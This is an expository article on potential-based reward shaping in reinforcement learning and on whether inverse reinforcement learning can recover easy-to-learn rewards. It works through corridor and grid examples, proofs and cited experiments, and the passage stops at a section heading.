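# Reward shaping and the learnability of reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

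## Rewards, optimal policies and learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations of a task. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and some are much easier for a learner to optimise than others. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed which additions to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. A year later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell studied how to extract a reward from observed, optimal behaviour, and asked whether IRL could be made to recover rewards that are easy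 to optimise.

### Markov decision processes

Both problems use the same model of a task, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s,a,s′), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. (Some MDPs have a horizon, a fixed number of steps, instead of the discount or alongside it.) A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. An episode is one run through the task. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

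G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets a discount of γ as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ.

The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and only then follows the policy. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action: how much better or worse it is than what the policy usually does there. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. A task can have several optimal policies, but they all share the same values, which carry a star, V* and Q*. These values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

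V*(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′)]

So the value of a state is the expected reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. For a given action a, the sum on the right is Q*(s,a), and an optimal policy takes the action with the largest Q* in each state. The equation replaces a sum over the whole future with a relation between neighbouring states, and many learning algorithms adjust their estimates until it holds.

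### A corridor of five squares

Take five squares in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts on square 0 and can move left or right, and a move left from square 0 leaves it where it is. Entering square 4 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns 0, and γ is 0.9. (Murphy uses a very similar grid to introduce the same ideas.)

The Bellman equation gives the values if one starts next to the goal and works backwards. From square 3, a move right earns 1 and ends the episode, so V*(3) = 1. From square 2, the best move earns nothing now and leads to a square worth 1, so V*(2) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the same way, V*(1) = 0.81 and V*(0) = 0.729. A move left delays the reward, and the last column of the table shows the effect.

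| Square | V* | Q* of moving right | Q* of moving left | Advantage of moving left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.073 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.656 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

An agent with this table could act optimally by choosing the action with the higher Q* at each step. But with γ = 1, every Q* in the table would equal 1, because an agent that moves left can always come back and collect the reward later, so the table would no longer distinguish good moves from bad ones.

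A learner has to build the table from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q* for every state and action. After each move, it shifts the corresponding estimate towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate at the new state. If all the estimates start at 0, they stay at 0 until the learner enters square 4, because every reward before then is also 0. Even after a dozen visits to square 3, the estimates don't favour right over left on any square.

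The learner's behaviour then depends on how it breaks ties. If it goes left or right with equal probability, it needs 20 moves on average to reach square 4, while the optimal policy needs 4. (For a corridor N moves long the average is N(N+1), or about ten thousand moves when N = 100.) If it breaks ties by going left, it stays on square 0 forever. Even reaching square 4 once improves the estimates very little. If the learner replaces its old estimates outright and, apart from ties, chooses the action with the highest estimate, the first arrival sets the value of moving right from square 3 to 1. The second sets the value of moving right from square 2 to 0.9, and only the fourth gives square 0 its value of 0.729.

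### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and the cost of training

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. A dense reward gives the learner a signal at most steps. The difference affects sample efficiency, which is how many interactions with the environment a learner needs to find a good policy. ManiSkill2, a collection of simulated robot tasks, has both kinds of reward. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) describes the sparse version as giving 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, so the reward is zero until the episode ends. The dense version rewards nearly every action, in amounts that steer the robot towards the intended movement. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, could learn a task with the dense reward and fail at the same task with the sparse one.

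A dense reward can change the optimal policy, which makes the comparison unfair. The corridor allows a cleaner comparison. If its reward is replaced with −1 for every move, including the last, the values of squares 3, 2, 1 and 0 become −1, −1.9, −2.71 and −3.439, and going right is still optimal. The two rewards rank all policies the same way, because a policy with value V under the goal reward has value 9V − 10 under the step penalty. Observing optimal agents in this corridor therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards, however many demonstrations are available.

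Q-learning behaves very differently under the two rewards. The estimates again start at 0, and the learner breaks every tie by going left, the worst choice. On its first move it bumps into the end of the corridor, and its estimate for that move drops to −1. The estimate for moving right is still 0, so it tries that next. Each action it has tried now has a lower estimate than the untried ones, so it moves beyond the squares it has already visited and enters square 4 on its twelfth move. Under the goal reward, the same learner with the same tie-breaking never left square 0.

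*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) showed that Q-learning with estimates starting at 0 and a reward of −1 per action reaches a goal within a number of steps of order n³ in any task with n states and deterministic moves where every state can be reached from every other. No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a better worst-case order. Earlier researchers had concluded that such learners could need exponentially many steps, or else needed extra machinery. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proved that either penalising each action or changing the initial values is enough to make the problem tractable.

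The second half of that result means that a reward is easy only for a particular learner, with particular starting estimates and a particular way of exploring. In the corridor, a learner whose estimates start at −10 gains nothing from the step penalty. Its updates compute −1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −10, which leaves its estimates unchanged, so it has no more guidance than the first learner, whose estimates started at zero.

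This may be why researchers do not agree on whether to call a step penalty sparse or dense. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) treats it as dense. It tests whether sending an agent back to its start at random moments helps it find the goal in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With −1 per step in an extended valley, the learning curves for different reset rates largely overlapped, because finding the goal was no longer the bottleneck. In the standard, shallower valley, the car reliably reached the goal unaided even with a sparse reward. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an agent to bring a crystal into a target orientation. It calls −1 per step with +100 at the target a sparse reward, because the penalty is the same whichever way the agent turns.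 A denser reward that depended on the direction and size of each turn trained the agent faster, though both agents performed equally well by the end. The penalty is dense if one counts nonzero rewards, but it carries no information about which way to go, so a learner has to find that out by trial and error.

In a corridor of five squares, a wrong move sets the agent back only a step or two. The number of attempts needed to learn grows much faster with the length of the task when one wrong move spoils the whole attempt. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, studied language models learning to solve mathematics problems, where the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The training method scores each answer against the average of a group of attempts at the same question. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns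 nothing from that question, just as the agent learns nothing from a row of zeros in the corridor. Yet of 3,000 wrong attempts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues therefore give a smaller reward, α, at the end of the correct stretch in a failed attempt. As long as α is below 1, a correct answer still earns more than any wrong one, so the best possible behaviour stays the same. For a simplified model of reasoning, a tree H steps deep in which few paths are correct, they proved that a standard algorithm needs at least about 2^H/H samples with the sparse reward and at most about H with the denser one. At a depth of 20, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 52,000 samples against 20.

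That proof concerns an idealised tree, but *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports a similar gap for a chain of states. The learner, like the one in the corridor, gets one more state right with each successful episode, working back from the goal. With n states to get right, the expected cost is at least 2^n − 1. Combining an extra reward learned from the agent's own successes with a bonus for exploring reduces the cost to an amount proportional to n. With the bonus alone, the cost is n times higher than that, because the learner finds the goal readily but still gets only one more state right per success.

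### Inferring the reward from behaviour

The input to IRL is an MDP without its reward, plus a record of an expert's behaviour in it. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) allow the record to be either the expert's whole policy or a set of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The output is a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In the corridor, the record could be the single walk 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and both the goal reward and the step penalty would be acceptable outputs. An imitator could copy the walk without a reward, but rewards are useful to learn because they can be hard to write by hand. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) note that even putting a peg into a hole takes a non-trivial reward function when the input is camera pixels. *Apprenticeship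 Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, gives the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify how to trade off different aims. A reward can also remain valid after changes that make a policy fail. If somebody swaps the corridor's controls, the policy "always press right" keeps the agent at square 0, but a reward for entering square 4 still describes the task, and retraining with it will find the new policy. Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's introduction to the field, *Learning from humans*. The amount of retraining needed depends on which reward IRL has returned.

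Most IRL methods train a policy many times before they return a reward, because they use a double loop. The method guesses a reward, trains a policy on it, compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's, changes the reward to narrow the gap, and starts again. In the version that Gleave and Toyer describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, and each pass raises the weight of features that the expert collects more of than the learner does. Training the policy is the inner loop, which takes most of the running time of each pass, according to Arora and Doshi. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes these two-loop methods from single-loop ones, which update the reward while training the policy. For the linear systems it treats, it replaces both loops with one convex optimisation problem. Chen, Zhang and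 colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the loop for robot-control tasks. They train a generative model on the expert's actions and use it to estimate how Q* changes as the action changes. From that estimate they reconstruct Q*, then V*, and finally the reward, using the Bellman equation. In most of their settings this was two to three times faster than the fastest competing method, with rewards of similar or better quality. Their method finds the reward without training a policy, but anyone who wants a policy for a changed environment still has to train one on that reward.

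## 1999: the rewards that can be added without changing the optimal policy

The learner in the corridor made no progress under the goal reward because nothing it did before reaching square 4 changed its reward. The natural remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides the learner towards the goal. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) tried this on a simulated bicycle, with an agent that had to learn both to balance and to ride to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle where it was heading towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

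The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose every move right gives a bonus of 0.3 on top of the goal reward, with γ = 0.9 as before. From square 3, entering the goal earns 1.3 and ends the episode. Stepping back to square 2 and forward again forever earns 0.3 on every second move, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.42, so the best policy never enters the goal. With a bonus of 0.2, the loop is worth about 0.95 and finishing is worth 1.2, so the best policy still enters the goal. Looping becomes better than finishing when the bonus exceeds about 0.27, but a designer can only calculate that threshold by already knowing what the goal is worth and how the squares connect.

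Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, rebuilt the bicycle problem as a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with the goal in the far corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Their agent got worse with practice because it learned to move in a loop instead of heading for the goal. Modern learners have the same problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO in two small mazes with a bonus for every step that shortened the straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for steps that lengthened it. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs. An episode that ran out of time earned 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 when the bonus used the same distances in the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999.

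### The theorem

Their idea is to take back the bonus for moving closer when the agent moves away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, illustrates this with a row of four states leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each step right, a step right and back gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Suppose instead that the four states are assigned the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the bonus for each step is the change in that number. A step right then gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a step left gives −1 − 3 = −4, so a step right and back gives −2 in total, the same as with no bonus.

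Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this general. They attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and pay a shaping reward on each move from s to s′:

F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner trains on R′ = R + F instead of R. By the theorem, a policy is optimal under R′ if and only if it is optimal under R. This holds for any transition probabilities and any Φ, including one that assigns higher values to worse states. Without discounting, the task must also be certain to end under every policy, in a state that yields no further reward.

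The word "potential" comes from physics, and *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the analogy in full. The energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights at which you start and finish, not on the path. Likewise, a shaping reward built from a potential adds an amount to the return that depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends, and on its length when there is discounting.

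Operations research had an equivalent result 24 years earlier. Porteus (1975), in *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, studied several ways to turn a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, one of these, which Porteus called the transformation method, matches the later theorem. Porteus wanted to reduce the calculation needed to find the best policy when the transitions and rewards are known. Ng and colleagues applied the idea to agents that have to learn by trial and error, and they added a partial converse, which is why the theorem is influential.

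### Why the optimal policy survives

The proof takes a few lines of algebra on the Bellman equation, written here for action values:

Q*(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The probabilities sum to 1, so Φ(s) can go inside the sum. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the bracket and take it away again. Since Φ(s′) does not depend on the next action a′, the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

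Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the bracket are now the shaped reward R′. If Q′ stands for Q* − Φ, the equation becomes

Q′(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [R′(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q′(s′,a′)]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one bounded solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal action values of the shaped task. In each state, shaping subtracts the same number, Φ(s), from the value of every action, so the ranking of the actions and the optimal policy stay the same.

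Nothing in this argument depends on the maximum. Replace it with the average over the actions that some fixed policy π takes, and the same steps give, for every policy,

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best value in some state under R therefore also falls exactly 0.1 short under R′, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original. The advantage Q(s,a) − V(s) does not change either, because Φ(s) cancels. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot tell R from R′, even if the agent makes mistakes that depend only on its advantages. Ng and Russell took up the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behavior the following year.

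There is a second proof, which adds up the shaping rewards along a single trajectory. Each state's potential enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, with the same power of γ both times. Everything cancels except the two ends:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T), where s_T is the state after T moves, shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. This holds for each trajectory separately, however the agent chooses its actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar rely on this because their agent sees only a few squares around itself. The 1999 theorem covers policies defined on full states, which such an agent cannot follow.

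### Why no other form carries the guarantee

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: for any shaping reward without the potential form, there are tasks in which adding it leads to suboptimal policies. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it isn't an addition.

The reason for the converse can be seen in a task with deterministic moves and a reward R that is zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal. A shaping reward F that is safe for any R must keep every policy optimal in this task, even when F is the only reward. This requires all the actions in a state to have the same value, V(s), so a move from s to s′ satisfies F(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) = V(s). Then F(s,a,s′) = V(s) − γV(s′), which is the potential form with Φ = −V.

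When moves are random, only the average of F over the possible next states has to satisfy this equation. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability, and a designer gives a reward of +1 for landing in x and −1 for landing in y. These rewards average zero, so the optimal policy stays the same. If the odds are instead 60 to 40 in favor of x, the action's average reward is 0.2 higher than it should be. Grześ (2017) makes the same point in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showing that rewards outside the potential form can preserve the optimal policy, but only if the designer fits them to particular transition probabilities. The potential form is the only one guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing about the transitions.

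The proof in the 1999 paper assumes that the designer knows nothing about which states can follow which, so a robot might jump across the room in one step. A designer usually knows more than this. In a maze, for example, the agent moves one square at a time and only the positions of the walls may be uncertain. Jenner and colleagues proved that bounded potentials are still the only safe addition given such partial knowledge, as long as the environment has what they call distinguishing actions. This condition requires that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, there are two different actions that could lead to them, so that in some version of the environment the agent controls which one it reaches.

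Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that only potential-based shaping is safe for all transition dynamics, but assumptions about the task can make other forms safe. In the corridor, for example, the bonus of 0.2 for moving right does not come from a potential but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, described the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task, which is wider than potential shaping. But a designer needs to know the task fairly well to use the additional changes, and people turn to shaping when they lack that knowledge.

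### The corridor with the best potential

Since V′ = V − Φ, choosing Φ = V* makes the optimal value of every state zero. In the corridor this means potentials of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 on squares 0 to 3, and 0 at the goal. The shaped reward for each move is then:

| Square | Φ | Reward for moving right | Reward for moving left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 ≈ −0.073 |
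| 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 |

The rewards for moving left equal the advantages worked out earlier for the unshaped corridor, because r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) is the advantage of a deterministic move. A mistake now lowers the reward immediately, whereas before shaping its effect appeared only in the goal reward at the end of the corridor. An agent that considers only its immediate reward (γ = 0) will therefore walk straight to the goal.

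The Q-learner that breaks ties by going left, and that never left square 0 under the goal reward, does well here. It tries left once on each square, receives a negative reward, and never tries it there again. It enters the goal on its eleventh move. By then its table is exactly right, with 0 for every move right and the figures in the last column for every move left. (Leaving the reward alone and starting the estimates at Φ would have the same effect, an equivalence that Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved.)

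The step penalty from the first section is also a shaped version of the goal reward. It is the goal reward multiplied by 9, plus shaping from a potential of 10 on every square except the goal, where the potential is 0. An ordinary move then gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the last move gives 9 + 0 − 10 = −1. This is why a policy with value V under the goal reward has value 9V − 10 under the penalty. This potential is flat away from the goal, whereas V* used as a potential rises towards the goal and penalises each wrong move immediately. The theorem guarantees that both potentials preserve the optimal policy, but it does not cover how quickly the learner finds it.

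Using V* as the potential requires having already solved the task. Ng and colleagues therefore suggested using a rough estimate of V*, because a person often knows roughly how far a state is from the goal without knowing how to get there.

### The 1999 experiments

They tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move north, south, east or west. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Each step cost 1, with no discounting, so the value of a state was minus the expected number of steps to the goal. From most squares, an agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so Ng and colleagues estimated the value as

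Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal)/0.8

The Manhattan distance counts the horizontal and vertical steps between two squares. A square 16 steps from the goal has a potential Φ₀ of −20. The experiment ran the learner with Φ₀, with half of Φ₀, and with no shaping.

With Φ₀, trying to move towards the goal brings an expected shaping reward of 0.8/0.8 = 1, which cancels the step's reward of −1. Trying to move away brings −1, for a total of −2. Without shaping, both moves give −1, so a learner that has not yet seen the goal cannot tell which is better. Half of Φ₀ is off from the values by a factor of two, but it gives totals of −0.5 and −1.5, which still rank the moves correctly. Shaping with it still helped, and one of the paper's points was that a potential can be useful when it is far from V*.

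In a second grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state now had to include the flags collected so far. Here the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals reached and t an estimate of the steps needed for the task. Each flag raises the potential by t/5, from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after the fourth flag. (The 0.5 treats the agent as being, on average, halfway to the next subgoal.) Between flags the potential is flat and gives no guidance, so the agent still has to find each flag by exploring. A more finely tuned potential, Φ₁, was also part of the comparison. Ng and colleagues concluded that potentials based on distances and subgoals can substantially reduce learning time. Both tests were small grids in which a person could write down a good estimate of V* from the map, which is the most favourable case for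 the method.

### Potentials at the end of an episode

Summing the shaping rewards along a trajectory leaves a term γᵀΦ(s_T), which vanishes when a task never ends. Most training uses episodes that do end, so the term depends on where the agent finishes. Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The reward is 0 for entering g₁ and 100 for entering g₂, so the agent should go to g₂. Let the potential be 0 in the state before them, 1,000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂. The shaped reward is then 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, and the agent prefers g₁ whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1), as almost every discount factor in use does.

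The fix is to set Φ to zero in the state where an episode ends. On its last move, the agent then loses all the potential it has built up, whichever ending it chooses. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the final move, but this does not work, because a difference in potential between the states just before the two endings can still change the optimal policy.

Grześ sets the potential to zero at any state where a trajectory stops, including one where a time limit cuts it off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero only at real endings and leave it unchanged at the time limit. With their limit of 324 steps and γ of 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential (0.99³²⁴ ≈ 0.04). With a limit of 20 steps, it could be more than 80%.

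If the potential Φ is set to zero at the end of an episode but is negative elsewhere, as when it equals minus the distance to the goal, ending the episode gives a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s), even if the ending is a bad one. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's mazes, a line of lava kills the agent on contact. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave 0.12. The total discounted shaping over an episode is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the optimal policy still avoids the lava, but an agent early in training hasn't learned to do so. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, against 22.5% without shaping. For a robot that can break, these early failures matter more than the guarantee about the final policy.

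### A discount that does not match

The γ in the shaping reward has to be the same γ the learner uses to discount its return. People often leave it out and use the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which looks like the more natural measure of progress. If the learner discounts, this adds an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct shaping reward at every step, which rewards the agent for being in a state with a high potential.

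In the corridor, let Φ be twice V*, so that square 3 has a potential of 2, square 2 has 1.8 and the goal has 0. With the plain difference, entering the goal from square 3 gives a reward of 1 − 2 = −1. Going back and forth between squares 3 and 2 gives −0.2 and +0.2 alternately, for a discounted total of −0.2/1.9 ≈ −0.11, so the agent does better by never finishing. With the correct form, the step back gives 0.9 × 1.8 − 2 = −0.38 and the step forward gives 0, for a discounted total of −0.38/0.19 = −2. Finishing still gives −1, so it is better by 1, as in the unshaped task.

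Shaping rewards written by language models can break the rule too. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), the generated rewards omit the discount factor and may include terms such as stagnation penalties, so the paper does not guarantee that they leave the optimal policy unchanged. It notes that a bonus given at every step is more dangerous than a one-time milestone bonus because it can favour longer episodes. It adds that a milestone bonus cannot accumulate but can still change which route the agent prefers.

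Even with the correct discount, a subtler mismatch remains because deep learning algorithms do not directly optimise the full discounted return. PPO uses short sums of rescaled rewards. With a negative potential, an agent that stands still earns (1 − γ)|Φ(s)| per step, and the undiscounted sum of these rewards grows large in a long episode. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's settings, 3 of 10 runs with a shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned. In those runs, an episode that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for reaching the goal. This seemed to explain the failures, so they added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings, which gave standing still a small penalty. Two of 10 runs still failed, for unknown reasons, while all 10 runs without shaping learned.

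### Potentials that change during training

A designer who does not know V* might let the agent estimate it and use the latest estimate as the potential. The 1999 proof assumes a fixed Φ, and some researchers believed that an agent could not settle on a policy until its potential had settled. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. If the agent leaves s at time t and arrives in s′ at time t′, the shaping reward should be

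F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

The shaping reward must use each state's potential at the time the agent visited it. The amount added when the agent arrives then equals the amount subtracted when it leaves, and the sum cancels as before. If the potential of s′ rises from 5 to 7 in between, and 7 is subtracted when the agent leaves, the agent loses 2 overall, and the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

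Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that could not help the agent. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, they gave each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered it. Another version drew the potential between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which on average rewards moving away. The potentials never settled in either version, yet across 100 repetitions the agents learned the 41-step route, though they took longer than agents without shaping. Changing potentials also limit the equivalence between shaping and setting initial estimates, because initial estimates cannot account for later changes.

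Many modern algorithms store past moves in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, which complicates shaping because the potential Φ may have changed since a move was stored. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of handling this. Recomputing only the arrival potential and keeping the old departure potential breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both with the current Φ gives valid shaping at that moment, but the learner then works through a series of slightly different tasks, and the theorem does not cover whether it converges. If the potential is built from the learner's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

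Potentials that change during training also seemed to offer a way to make any bonus safe, including the one that sent the bicycle in circles. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a second value function on the negative of the bonus and used its current estimates as a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. On their grid, the bonus that had trapped the agent now sped up its learning. But in Devlin and Kudenko's derivation, shaping is harmless because it lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, the current potential, and a potential that differs between actions can change their order. Harutyunyan and colleagues reasoned that starting the potential at zero would avoid this, but it moves away from zero as soon as training begins. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts, Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion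 can alter the optimal policy. Their own method adds the bonus directly to the reward and shrinks it during training, so that by the end the agent is learning from the original reward.

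## 2000: the question whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover easy rewards

The 1999 theorem showed designers how to add guidance to a reward without changing which policies are optimal. It also implies that a demonstration cannot identify a unique reward, because any reward that explains it has infinitely many shaped versions that explain it equally well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the set of all rewards that fit a known policy and proposed a way to choose one.

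### The rewards that fit a known policy

Ng and Russell attach the reward to states alone, which keeps the algebra short. A task with n states then has a reward vector R with n entries. Assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy. Rename the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is a₁, and let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The value of the expert's policy satisfies V = R + γP_a₁V, so

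V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state. (The reward in the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out.) Ng and Russell proved that a state reward makes the policy optimal if and only if

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, for every other action a.

In the corridor, the reward can be placed on the squares, so that the agent collects R(4) on square 4 and the episode ends one move later. The expert always moves right. The condition then requires that, from each of squares 0 to 3, moving right leads to a square worth at least as much as moving left does. A reward of 1 on square 4 gives squares 0 to 4 values of 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A penalty of −1 on squares 0 to 3 gives values of −3.439, −2.71, −1.9, −1 and 0. Both rewards satisfy the condition,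 and so does any sum or positive multiple of them, because the condition is a set of linear inequalities with zero on the right-hand side.

The reward that is zero everywhere is also consistent with the expert's policy, since it makes every policy optimal. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward but still admits rewards arbitrarily close to it, as Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the 2000 paper.

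### The linear programme

Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. The reward should separate the expert's action from the next-best action as widely as possible, and it should be small. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting problem as

maximise Σₛ min over a ≠ a₁ of [(P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

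subject to the fitting conditions and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state. P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. The quantity in square brackets is the expected value of the next state after the expert's action, minus the same quantity after action a. Apart from a factor of γ, this is the action gap, Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a). The minimum picks out the strongest rival in each state. The L1 norm ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without the bound R_max the gap could grow without limit, because doubling a reward doubles all its gaps.

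A computer can solve this efficiently as a linear programme. The L1 penalty tends to make the reward zero in all but a few states, as The Gradient explains. If λ exceeds a threshold, the reward is zero everywhere, so according to Vaidyanath the best λ lies just below it.

The paper contains two more algorithms. One handles tasks with too many states to list by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features and checking the conditions on a sample of states. The other needs only recorded trajectories from the expert. It starts with a random policy and finds feature weights under which the expert's return exceeds that policy's. It then trains a new policy on the resulting reward, adds that policy to the comparison set, and repeats. If the expert's return is lower than that of a policy in the set, the shortfall counts double.

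These choices favour simple rewards, which Ng and Russell distinguished from easy ones. In their closing discussion, they noted that shaping can make a task much easier to learn without affecting the optimal policy, and then asked, as quoted in *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), "Can we design IRL algorithms that recover 'easy' rewards?"

### Why comparing returns cannot find an easy reward

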